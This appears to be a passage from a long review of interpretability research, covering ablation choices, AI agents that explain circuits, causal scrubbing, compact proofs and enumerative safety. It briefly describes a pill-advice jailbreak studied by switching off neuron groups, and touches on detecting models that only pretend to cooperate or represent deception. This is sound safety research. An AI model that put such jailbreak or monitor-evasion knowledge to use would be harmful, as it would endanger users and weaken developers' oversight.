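The last row concerns whether to average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model scores 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit scores 3 and 1.5. Averaging the scores first gives 2.25 / 2.5, or 90 per cent. Calculating each prompt's percentage first gives 75 and 150 per cent, which average 112.5 per cent. Some combinations of choices put the circuit's score above 100 per cent and others below zero. Miller and colleagues say that Wang and colleagues would have had much less confidence in the circuit if they had seen such scores, and might have included different edges.

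Two other published circuits were similarly sensitive to the ablation method. One completes the documentation of Python functions in a small model without MLPs. It did much better when Miller and colleagues replaced the ablated edges' values with averages than when they used values from another prompt. The other circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. It was never right with values from another prompt, because that prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and so supplied a wrong answer. This doesn't refute the original study, which set out to find where the model recalls the sport and didn't claim a full circuit.

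Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Under zero ablation, the indirect-object circuit would also have to work out that a name should come next. Wang and colleagues replaced activations with averages, which already supplied that information. Neither method is wrong, but a faithfulness score means little unless the reader knows which one was used. The seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues surveyed all used different procedures, so their scores are not directly comparable.

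### Effects on deployed models

None of these studies reports that a developer changed a deployed model because of a case study. The closest result is Merullo and colleagues' repair of GPT-2 Medium on the Coloured Objects task, but they were testing the circuit on an old research model and had to point its attention heads at the wrong colours themselves. Kapl and colleagues' work on ways of training language models is nearer to practice, but they used induction heads to help explain the effects of existing methods. So far, the documented uses of finished case studies are in research, mostly on interpretability itself.

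## Can language-model agents supply depth at scale?

If a language model could explain a circuit for a few dollars, researchers could study every behaviour they cared about in depth. Several groups built systems with this aim in 2026. Some are *agents*, language models that can run tools or code, read the results and decide what to do next. They usually start from a search algorithm's list of the parts that matter and work out what each part does, so any mistake in the list carries over into the explanation.

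### How an agent investigates one part

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built an agent called HyVE that works through a circuit one part at a time. Here is how it handled head 16.1 of Llama-3-8B, which was adding three numbers:

1. **Observe.** The agent wrote and ran code to inspect the head. From the last position, the head attended to the third number and, to a lesser extent, to the start-of-text token.
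2. **Propose.** It suggested that the head was the main carrier of the third number to the last position.
3. **Test.** If so, ablating the head should make the model's answers much worse. Accuracy didn't fall, so the agent rejected the proposal.
4. **Revise.** It then proposed that the head was a backup, needed only when heads 15.3 and 15.31 were missing. Ablating it along with those two caused a further large drop, which supported the new proposal.

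The second answer matches the role the researchers worked out by hand. HyVE allows three such rounds for each part, then keeps its latest guess as a tentative explanation. Finding a backup head in two rounds is impressive, since Wang and colleagues discovered them by accident. However, by 2026 a language model could have been trained on descriptions of them.

### Six published circuits

In March 2026, Haklay and colleagues, in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, compared a similar agent with human researchers. They gave Claude Opus 4.1 the parts of six circuits from published studies. The circuits ranged from 8 to 64 heads. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model uses the largest one to track which object is in which box.

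For each part, the agent had 20 prompts and four tools. It could patch activations, look up where a head attends, list the tokens in a prompt, and use the *logit lens*, which converts the model's state at a middle layer into scores for the next word. In each round it wrote three to five hypotheses and chose experiments to test them. It also wrote new prompts. To check whether a head in the indirect-object circuit responded only to acts of giving, it tried "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to". In another prompt it replaced the people with a company and its client. Over three runs it made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per analysis.

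Claude then grouped the parts that seemed to share a role, and GPT-5 judged which of the human descriptions each of Claude's explanations matched. Haklay and colleagues called the agent competitive, though it usually fell short of a perfect match. A much simpler system did about as well. It ran the same tools on ten prompts, chose the comparison prompts for patching at random, and had Claude write the explanation in a single pass.

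Either the agent's freedom to choose its own experiments adds little, or the scoring can't detect what it adds. The researchers favour the second reading because the score depends only on the final explanation. They also found three reasons to distrust the score.

### Why agreement with a published account proves little

The first reason is that the paper may have been in the model's training data. When the researchers asked Claude to describe the indirect-object circuit without running experiments, it listed the classes of heads and their numbers. It listed the S-inhibition and induction heads correctly, but included heads 1.4 and 2.2 among the duplicate token heads, where Wang and colleagues don't list them. During the analysis, Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the paper's terms, so a reader could easily have missed that it could recall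 the circuit. GPT-5, the judge, could recall it too.

To find out how much the memory mattered, the researchers corrupted the tool results by mixing in shuffled ones:

noisy result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Both systems got much worse once α passed 0.7, so they weren't simply reciting the paper. Below that level, the noise made little difference, perhaps because Claude was relying on memory or because the real pattern was still visible.

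Secondly, a model can guess the algorithm. Claude showed no sign of knowing the paper on tracking objects in boxes, but it still described an algorithm close to the published one without running an experiment. Researchers have published detailed circuit studies of only a few behaviours, and a plausible guess about one of them is often right.

The third problem is that the human answer may be wrong or incomplete. Tigges and colleagues had labelled head 2.6 in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model a previous token head. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so the researchers checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases. The label is too simple, though understandable, because it came from work on a single task and 42 per cent is still a strong preference for a head that can attend to any earlier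 token. An agent that described the head more accurately would be scored lower for disagreeing with the label. The researchers found similar mismatches among the heads said to fetch an object's value in the box-tracking circuit.

### Interchanging the parts

Haklay and colleagues therefore proposed a test that needs no human answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping one for the other should barely change the model's predictions. The researchers copied the weights that decide where a head attends, and separately those that decide what it writes, from one head to the other. They measured how far the next-word probabilities moved over 40 prompts:

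distance between two heads = ½ × (shift from swapping attention weights + shift from swapping output weights)

They then scored each grouping with the *silhouette*, a standard measure of how well separated a set of groups is. For one head, it is

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the head's average distance to the others in its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, the silhouette is 0.5. A negative value means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. These are the averages for the five tasks they tested:

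| Task | Random groups | Human groups | Agent, mean (best run) | Single pass, mean (best run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

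The average automatic grouping is better than a random one and usually worse than the human one. In three of the five tasks, the agent's best run beat the human grouping, so a researcher could run the agent several times and keep the run with the highest silhouette score. The human grouping for coloured objects has a silhouette score of only 0.02, which also suggests that published accounts are imperfect answer keys.

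The test covers only the grouping, so the silhouette score wouldn't change if an agent put the three name mover heads together but described all of them wrongly. The researchers present the work as a proof of concept.

### Circuits that no paper describes

Khan and colleagues avoided memorisation by using circuits that nobody had written about. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, uses 84 of InterpBench's small transformers with known circuits and leaves out the indirect-object models. The 84 circuits have 163 parts in total, about two each. The agent sees examples of inputs and outputs but isn't told the task. It gives each part one of five role labels, writes a description of what the part does, and then says what the whole circuit computes. Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models:

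| Model running HyVE | Role labels correct | Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | Task identified | Code ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The two best results, 79 per cent on roles and 83 per cent on tasks, come from different models. The role labels are also easy to guess. Of the 163 parts, 72 are labelled "mapper", so an agent that always gave that answer would score 44 per cent. The written descriptions are closer to what a researcher wants from a case study, and no model scored above 0.59 on them.

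Validation was the weak step. On a sample of 17 parts, the three commercial models nearly always proposed roles that followed from their observations, but many of their tests couldn't settle whether the proposed role was right. One network in the benchmark follows the Tracr program that counts "x"s. An agent claimed that this network's attention head attends mainly to the x's, but the head attends evenly to all the letters so far. The agent tested its claim by ablating the head and checking whether the output changed. The output should change under either account, so the test could show only that the head mattered.

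GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed to run, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote working code for weaker tests. When the researchers removed the validation step, the share of tasks identified fell by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model, so a first guess based only on observation was often enough to score well.

Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, using the same underlying model as HyVE but none of its fixed steps. Claude Code identified the task as often as HyVE did (77 per cent), but it intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it only looked at the network's activity, and in 4 it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. A correct answer on this benchmark therefore does not guarantee that the agent examined the circuit.

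The addition circuit in Llama-3-8B was the only test on an ordinarily trained model. Among its ten parts, the researchers deliberately kept some that look important under the logit lens but have little effect when ablated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight parts correctly and two partly. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had identified the most tasks on the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong, mostly because it treated the misleading signals as causes. Researchers evidently can't use high scores on small artificial networks to decide which agent to trust on a real one, although ten parts of one circuit are too few to rank the models.

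### Reading attribution graphs automatically

Grouping the features of an attribution graph into supernodes is similar work, and three projects automated it in 2026, each in a different way.

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu used the simplest method. GPT-5 mini describes each feature in the graph from five passages that activate it and the words it promotes. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches, and makes a final pass to merge or drop groups. They tested this on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, in Gemma-2 2B. The pipeline found a supernode for the middle step (Texas, in that example) in 97 of them. Two of the other three graphs contained features for the middle step that the pipeline missed, and the third contained none.

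Questions about capitals are a familiar test, so the researchers also looked for new examples by running the pipeline on 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia. GPT-5.4 rated the graphs for signs of interesting computation, and the researchers reviewed the top 10 by hand and found two worth reporting. In one, the model continues "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers and streams were active although the text doesn't mention water, and the model's longer continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers take this as a sign of planning but report no intervention to test it. Since they reviewed only ten graphs, nobody knows how many interesting ones the filter discarded.

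In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) classify features by fixed rules instead of asking a language model to group them. They measure each feature's activity on several short prompts about the same concepts. On the Dallas prompt, for example, one feature is most active on "is", which alone doesn't show what the feature does. On the other prompts it is active on "the", "as" or "is", always just before "capital", so the rules label it "say capital".

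The researchers tested the labels by weakening the features for one state and strengthening those for Texas, to try to change the model's answer from the first state's capital to Austin. This worked for 40 of 49 states with their own feature groups, for 38 when a person had labelled the Texas features, and for none with randomly chosen features. The rules had lower success rates in other tests, with 73 per cent across all pairs of states, 78 per cent for book authors, 42 per cent for company founders and 19 per cent for painters. These rates are generous because the researchers counted the best result from several combinations of features and strengths for each pair, though they did the same for the random features.

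The most ambitious of the three projects is *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which groups MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by which input words activate them and which output words they promote. A language model then writes a label for each group, and a second one scores the label by how well it predicts both. On eight groups from the Dallas circuit, the automatic labels predicted the inputs about as well as an expert's labels did (an average correlation of 0.77 against 0.78) and the outputs better (0.81 against 0.65). Each automatic label was the best of 20 attempts.

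Arora and colleagues then applied the method to a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. A user in a hurry mentions five leftover pills, and the model sometimes recommends taking them all at once. In their runs it gave harmful advice 28 per cent of the time. They switched each group of neurons off, or doubled its activity, and counted again:

| Automatic label of the group | Harmful advice, group off | Harmful advice, group doubled |
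|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first group has only 13 neurons, and nobody had studied this circuit before, so finding it is a success for automation. The labels are less reliable than the groups. Switching off the neurons had the opposite effect to what their labels suggest: harmful answers doubled without the "unsafe pill advice framing" neurons and disappeared without the "medication safety deflection" neurons.

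### Coherent labels that explain nothing

Patel, Zhang and Hu found a related failure when they ran their pipeline on about 200 addition problems. The automatic labels, such as "plus sign", "digit tokens" and "year digits", were too coarse to show parallel streams like those in Haiku's graph for 36 + 59. Only 12 of the 1,885 supernodes had names referring to any arithmetic mechanism.

The same supernodes did well on the usual automatic tests. Given a supernode's description, a language model picked the one feature that belonged to it from ten candidates 87 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing. Patel, Zhang and Hu conclude that these scores measure whether a group is coherent, and a group can be coherent without showing how the model gets its answer. In the main comparison, on 15 human-annotated graphs, the pipeline had matched or beaten the human supernodes on the same kind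 of score, so that result is weaker evidence than it first appears.

### The cost of a graph

Fully annotating one graph by hand can take one to two researcher-hours. The pipeline costs about $0.05 for a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features and about $0.60 for a dense one with nearly 600. The 1,000 Wikipedia graphs therefore cost roughly $50 in computing, plus the cost of the ratings, while annotating them by hand could take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, or 25 to 50 working weeks for one person. If we assume, for illustration, that a researcher's hour costs $60, annotating a graph by hand costs $60 to $120, or 1,200 to 2,400 times the pipeline's $0.05.

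The five cents cover grouping and labeling but no experiments. HyVE, which does run experiments, cost between $0.40 and $1.76 per circuit with the commercial models, or roughly $0.20 to $0.90 per part. At that rate, the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit would cost $5 to $24. Computing is so cheap that the main expense is now the person who checks whether the agent's tests were any good. Khan and colleagues recommend using agents as assistants whose failed or incomplete experiments stay visible to a human reviewer. This is sensible, but the review uses up some of the researcher time that agents save.

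### Results from the second half of 2026

These studies used older models, and newer ones should at least write code that runs, but the available results suggest that they still make questionable choices. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can search a sparse autoencoder for the right feature for a topic, such as Portuguese or real estate, and compares their choice with an expert's. Claude Opus 5 chose the expert's feature in 25 of 60 attempts and Claude Sonnet 5 in 24. Opus 5 tested the expert's feature and then preferred another one 27 times, while Sonnet 5 did so 9 times and passed over the feature without testing it 21 times. A disagreement doesn't prove that the agent was wrong, for the same reason that head 2.6 may not deserve its label, but Sonnet 5 often decided without running the obvious test.

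Newer systems are designed to require testing. *Mechanist* (2026) divides the work among four agents running on Claude Opus 4.7, one of which only checks the experiments, and has GPT-5.4 review the results independently. In *From Input to Output* (2026), at least 80 per cent of the texts that fit an explanation of a feature must activate the feature, and at least 80 per cent of the near misses must leave it inactive. The agent must also predict which words the feature promotes when it is strengthened. Fixed thresholds prevent an agent from declaring success without evidence, but they work best for single features, where the right test is the same every time. Each hypothesis about a circuit needs a new test, and devising tests was HyVE's weakest step.

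*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) argues that agents don't need to be superhuman to be useful, because much of interpretability is repetitive inspection. It also suggests, without direct evidence, that developers are already training frontier models on tasks that resemble this research. If they are, memorised answers will become harder to rule out, and researchers will need more networks whose workings are known in advance but unpublished.

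## Can a near-complete account of one behaviour support a safety claim?

Suppose a developer has what agents can't yet reliably supply, a near-complete and well-tested account of one behaviour in one model. How much the account helps with safety depends on what the developer wants to claim. Take the jailbreak in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct sometimes told a hurried user to take five leftover pills at once. A developer could make at least four claims about it, and they need very different amounts of evidence:

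| Claim | Example | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The model contains neurons that push it towards the harmful advice | An effect in at least one tested case |
| Cause | Those neurons produced the advice that this user got | An intervention on the same prompt, with rival causes ruled out |
| Repair | Switching them off removed the behaviour | That no other route leads to it, on any wording that triggers it |
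| Absence | Nothing in the model will give dangerous advice on any prompt | Something about the whole model and every input |

A detailed study of one behaviour can support the claim that a mechanism exists, even if its account of the behaviour is incomplete. For example, switching off one group of neurons eliminated the harmful advice, so that advice depended on something in the group.

A researcher who has the exact prompt and can rerun the model on it can also make a causal claim, though it may only be about probability. The intact model gave bad advice in only 28 per cent of runs, so the ablation shows that the neurons made bad advice more likely, but not that a particular user would have got a different reply without them.

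Repair is much harder. If naming the indirect object were dangerous, and a developer of GPT-2 small knew only about the three name mover heads, removing them would barely help, because backup heads would take over. Adding the backups to the account wouldn't guarantee a successful repair either, because even the full circuit failed the hardest completeness test, which removes sets of heads, as a repair would.

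An absence claim is about everything else the model does, so an account of one behaviour can't reach it.

A causal or repair claim also depends on whether the explanation behind it is right. Most circuit papers check this with lenient faithfulness scores, and researchers have devised stricter tests.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) uses an explanation to identify changes that shouldn't affect how well the model performs. If, under the explanation, a part of the model depends on only one fact about the input, a researcher can replace that part's output with the output it gives on any other input that shares the fact, and the model should do as well as before.

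Redwood's example is a small network that gets three numbers. According to the explanation, part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks the second, part D checks whether either passed, and part C does nothing relevant. The researcher runs the network on (5, 6, 7) and takes replacements from (8, 0, 4):

| Part | On (5, 6, 7) | On (8, 0, 4) | Swap allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: first number above 3 | yes | yes | Yes |
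| B: second number above 3 | yes | no | No |
| C: irrelevant | anything | anything | Yes |
| D: A or B | yes | yes | Yes |

Suppose the explanation is wrong and A actually checks for numbers above 6. Running the network on (8, 0, 4) with A's output from (5, 6, 7) exposes the mistake. The explanation permits the swap, because 8 and 5 are both above 3, but A outputs "no" for 5. B also outputs "no", so the network gives the wrong answer.

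The algorithm makes all the permitted swaps at once, working back from the output and choosing replacements at random. The score is the share of the model's performance that remains. A more specific explanation permits more swaps, which makes the test harder to pass.

Redwood tested an explanation of a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. The explanation named three attention heads and what each one checks. It recovered 88 per cent of the performance when it included details of how the first two heads work, 84 per cent when it included details of the third instead, and 72 per cent when it included both. Even 72 per cent overstates how well the explanation did, because the scrubbed model's loss was 1.22, while a model that ignored the string and always gave the same odds would have had a loss of 0.57.

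The textbook account of induction heads did worse. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* examined a two-layer model without MLPs, on text where copying from earlier is likely to help. Replacing the induction heads' outputs with those from unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the researchers measured how much of that gap each explanation closed:

| Explanation of the induction heads' inputs | Gap closed |
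|---|---|
| One head records the previous token, and the rest comes straight from the current token | 35% |
| The first-layer heads also contribute through their average attention | 62% |
| Matching also uses the last three tokens | 76% |
| Several first-layer heads run normally, with no claim about how they work | 91% |
| Three of those heads act as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |

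The score fell from 91 to 86 per cent in the last row because the researchers made a more specific claim, which they preferred despite the lower score. A causal scrubbing score therefore means little unless readers also know how specific the explanation is.

Variengien, who co-wrote the indirect-object study, later scrubbed its circuit, which had scored 87 per cent on the paper's faithfulness test. When he scrubbed every attention head outside the circuit but left the MLP layers alone, the figure was 50 per cent. When he preserved only the direct connections between heads inside the circuit, it was 22 per cent. The results lowered his opinion of the explanation somewhat, but he didn't think they seriously undermined the paper.

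The results also varied greatly from prompt to prompt. In the first test, the logit difference averaged 1.85 with a standard deviation of 2.13. If the differences are normally distributed, the scrubbed model gave the wrong name the higher logit on about one prompt in five. This spread matters more than the average for a causal claim about a single incident.

A few months after publication, the Redwood team commented that explanations this incomplete might be good enough for alignment work or might be close to useless. In a later review, co-author Buck Shlegeris described the study's main contribution as negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability. He thinks nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a model that isn't a toy. But the account of modular addition, a toy case, held up well when a commenter tested it with causal scrubbing.

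An explanation can pass causal scrubbing and still be wrong, because the test can't separate two properties that always occur together in the data. If every dangerous request in a test set contains the word "overdose", the explanation that a part detects danger will pass even if the part responds only to that word. Ignoring parts that work against the right answer, like GPT-2's negative heads, can also make an incomplete explanation look complete. Redwood suggests exposing omissions by letting an adversary add detail to the explanation wherever that changes the score most.

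### Proofs about a small transformer

Causal scrubbing tests a sample of inputs, so it can miss failures on inputs outside that sample. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to prove a minimum accuracy over all inputs. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and the models' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

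The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in value multiplies the attention by about 3.4. On the sequence 12, 50, 31, 7, almost all the attention goes to 50. On 49, 50, 49, 49, the 50 gets only about 53 per cent (3.4 divided by 3.4 + 3), which leaves a thinner margin over 49.

The proof has two pieces. One is a program that calculates a number from the model's weights, and the other is a mathematical argument that this number can never exceed the true accuracy. Whatever the explanation leaves out, the proof assumes to take the values that would hurt the model most. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the arithmetic the program needs, and compared 102 strategies, including these:

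| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing; it runs every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The head's two jobs can be analysed separately, and order barely matters | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also, larger numbers get more attention whatever the last number is | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The cubic proof relies on a theorem about this kind of transformer. To cover the sequence 12, 50, 31, 7, the proof only needs to check simpler sequences that keep the 50 and the final 7 and use at most one other number, such as 12, 50, 12, 7 and 31, 50, 31, 7. If the model gets all of these right, it gets the original right. Many inputs share the same simpler sequences, which reduces the computation by a factor of about four million. The proof also guarantees a lower accuracy, because it counts an input as wrong if the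 model might fail on any of its simpler sequences.

Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because they take the worst case for each part of the calculation separately. Suppose two parts each contribute 5 or −5, always with opposite signs. Their total is 0, but a proof that treats them separately has to use −5 for both, or −10 in total. Gross and colleagues avoided some of this loss by using their knowledge of which parts hardly vary. Without that step, the sub-cubic proof guaranteed only 34.9 per cent for about the same amount of arithmetic.

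Proofs offer a way to grade an explanation, since a better explanation should allow a shorter proof or a higher guarantee. There is suggestive evidence for this. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be higher for models whose attention more closely matched the simple rule.

The obstacle is noise in the weight matrices that are multiplied to produce the attention rule. Each matrix is close to a simple approximation, with a small, patternless remainder. Simplifying the matrices one by one in the proof required assuming that the remainders combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues, who studied one-layer models, suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer.

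A guaranteed average also doesn't show that a harmful behaviour is absent. A bound of 95.3 per cent allows about 790,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, and the proof doesn't rule out that they fall on the inputs where errors matter most. Brute force can check every input only because the task is tiny. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token prompts. The method also needs a formal definition of success, which exists for finding the largest number but not for avoiding dangerous medical advice.

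*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any causal explanation, however researchers found it, and lists further work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). Gross and colleagues propose estimating typical behaviour instead of the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, is pursuing that idea.

### Models with a few hundred parameters

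In January 2026 ARC published *AlgZoo*, a set of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters trained on simple tasks, as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely. The largest model that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC also put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters, but failed.

ARC expects an explanation to produce a *mechanistic estimate* of the model's accuracy, deduced from its weights rather than measured on examples. A good estimate should be at least as close to the true value as random sampling gets with the same amount of computing. For full understanding, ARC also uses *surprise accounting*. Each check on the weights that could easily have come out differently adds bits of surprise, and the total should not exceed the bits of optimisation used to select the weights.

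The models that ARC has studied most read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second-largest. The smallest example has 10 parameters and a list of two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it only has to find the smaller one. ARC showed that its decision depends on the sign of

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in six regions of the plane. In four regions, their relative sizes guarantee the right answer. In the other two they are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048, so the model errs only when the numbers are almost tied. The geometry gives an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to find that out. The checks cost 14 + 4 + 22 = 40 bits, which ARC considers plausible for full understanding.

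Going through the regions one by one doesn't scale, because their number grows exponentially with the length of the list. The 432-parameter model has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. For this model, ARC looked for features instead and found two neurons that track the maximum. After the model reads 0.3, 1.2, 0.5 and 1.7, one neuron holds about 1.2, the largest number before the latest, and the other holds about 0.5, the amount by which the latest number exceeds that earlier maximum. Three more neurons compute related quantities. ARC used these findings to build its own network with 22 neurons, which is right 99 per cent of the time.

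Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to those in its own network. It also had no way to account for the errors in its approximations. It therefore has no good estimate of the model's accuracy. ARC says that an estimate as good as one from sampling would be a major research breakthrough.

Most safety claims need much less than full understanding. ARC's partial analysis already supports the existence claim that the network keeps a running maximum. A developer claiming that nothing else in the network matters would also need to explain the other 11 neurons. The model in the pill study is about 18 million times larger than this network.

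### What one behaviour leaves out

Even a complete explanation of the pill advice would not show how the same model responds to a request for malware, or whether it behaves differently when it appears to be under test. It also would not show how many other behaviours like these there are.

Within the behaviour, the account covers only the prompts that researchers chose. Suppose a model does something harmful on 1 prompt in 10,000. A set of 100 test prompts has about a 1 per cent chance of including such a case, but in a service that handles a million prompts a day, the harm would occur about 100 times daily. An account can also miss much more common variations. A forum post, *GPT-2's IOI behavior is defined…*, tested the indirect-object task on sentences like "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to". The published procedure discards repeated names, and both names repeat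 here, so it doesn't specify an answer, although GPT-2 small still completes the sentence correctly.

Self-repair adds a further difficulty, since a second route may become visible only after someone removes the first. *The Hydra Effect* reports this at the level of whole layers. When researchers ablate one layer of attention heads, a later layer appears to take over its function. This most weakens claims to have repaired a model, but it also complicates causal claims, since ablating the true cause of a behaviour may not change it.

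A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* generalizes the objection. The commenter argues that answering even one question about a model with certainty requires understanding the whole model, because hidden structure anywhere else in it could invalidate the answer. The commenter used to hope that good approximate arguments would be enough, but has become less optimistic because of self-repair and negative heads.

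This argument is decisive against absence claims. It matters less for existence claims, which one good experiment can establish whatever else the model contains.

One reply is that deep studies show what an adequate explanation looks like. Gao concedes in the same essay that every current technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise, and sees this as a measure of how much progress remains. It took detailed work on a two-layer model to show that the textbook account of induction heads recovers only 35 per cent of their effect there. Someone relying only on plausible descriptions, from a person or an agent, could not have noticed a gap of that size. This is a reason to use deep studies to calibrate other methods, but it doesn't make any particular deployed model safer.

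A near-complete account of one behaviour can support a safety claim if that behaviour is the one that matters. When a model has given lethal advice in testing, an account of the mechanism can show its developer whether a fix acts on the cause or only on the wording of the test prompts. The developer can then make the modest claim that, on these kinds of prompt, the known routes no longer lead to this advice. Such a claim is useful when the harm is severe and the developer can name it in advance, but it doesn't cover harms that nobody has thought to test.

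Explanations may also be useful without anyone reading them. Redwood proposes searching for explanations of why a weak, trusted model and a strong, untrusted one take similar actions, then judging from the structure of those explanations whether the strong model is only pretending to cooperate. ARC hopes to use mechanistic estimates to predict rare events that sampling would almost never catch, as its 10-parameter analysis did for an error of 1 in 13,000. Neither has shown that its approach works on a language model, and the 432-parameter network suggests that this is still far off. For now, a developer looking for behaviours that nobody has listed has to examine the whole model less thoroughly, for example by searching a catalogue of its features.

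## Can shallow coverage of a whole model support a safety claim?

Even a complete account of one behaviour can't show that the rest of a model is free of dangerous ones. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described how interpretability might make this possible. If they could list every feature in a model, they could check claims about all or none of its features by going through the list. This hope is now called *enumerative safety*.

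The Anthropic researchers suggested aiming for subtle claims, such as that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. A developer might try to show, for instance, that deception features feed into summaries of novels but never into the model's reports on its own work. The researchers thought it was wrong to aim for the more obvious claim that the model has no deception feature, because a model that understands people has to represent deception, if only to follow the plot of a spy novel. A complete list of the model's features would also include dangers nobody had thought to look for.

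Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, explained why ordinary testing can't establish that "a model will never lie". Machine learning normally measures averages over some range of inputs, whereas this claim is about the worst case, including inputs unlike any in training. He thought researchers might be able to cover all of a model's behaviour "in some sense" by going through a complete set of its features, but he called the idea vague and highly speculative, with "a significant chance of not working".

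### What the list has to get right

The plan needs at least five things to be true:

1. The dictionary contains every feature, including those that matter only on unusual inputs.
2. Each feature is a single direction in the model's activity, so a list of directions covers everything the model represents.
3. The description of each feature is accurate wherever the feature is active, including when it is only weakly active.
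4. Danger is visible in the features or in the connections between them, and whoever reads the list recognises it.
5. People can trust the language model that writes the descriptions, since nobody could write millions of them by hand.

Today's dictionaries fail the first condition, because wider ones find features that narrower ones miss. The second condition is in doubt. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* treats single directions as fragments of larger multidimensional shapes, such as the helix that some models use to represent numbers, though the company still finds directions useful.

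The pill jailbreak shows how the third and fourth conditions can fail together. Two groups of neurons did the opposite of what their labels suggested, so an auditor checking the labels for signs of danger would have flagged the wrong group.

On the fifth condition, Olah worried about relying on AI to audit the safety of AI. He thought workarounds might make interpretability fail in the same cases as other safety methods. He saw a possible middle ground in which AI speeds up the work and people verify the important parts.

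Average description scores are also not enough to support a safety claim. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe an extreme case in research notes that Google DeepMind's interpretability team released in March 2025. Suppose a dictionary has 100,000 features (the numbers are invented). Each of 96,000 features responds to one particular word pair, and the other 4,000 are unreadable and represent everything else. The average feature looks very readable, although nearly everything of interest passes through the unreadable ones. The team recommends weighting each feature's score by how often the feature is active. This corrects the average but gives almost no weight to a rare, dangerous feature.

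Even a partial list of a model's safety-related features takes a lot of work. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that safety concepts are rare in text and that describing features in detail is prohibitively expensive. In *Safe-SAIL*, they produced explanations for 1,758 of these features, covering pornography, politics, violence and terror. A developer could use this catalogue to look for those kinds of content, but not to judge whether a model would sabotage the developer's research.

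### One token in ten million

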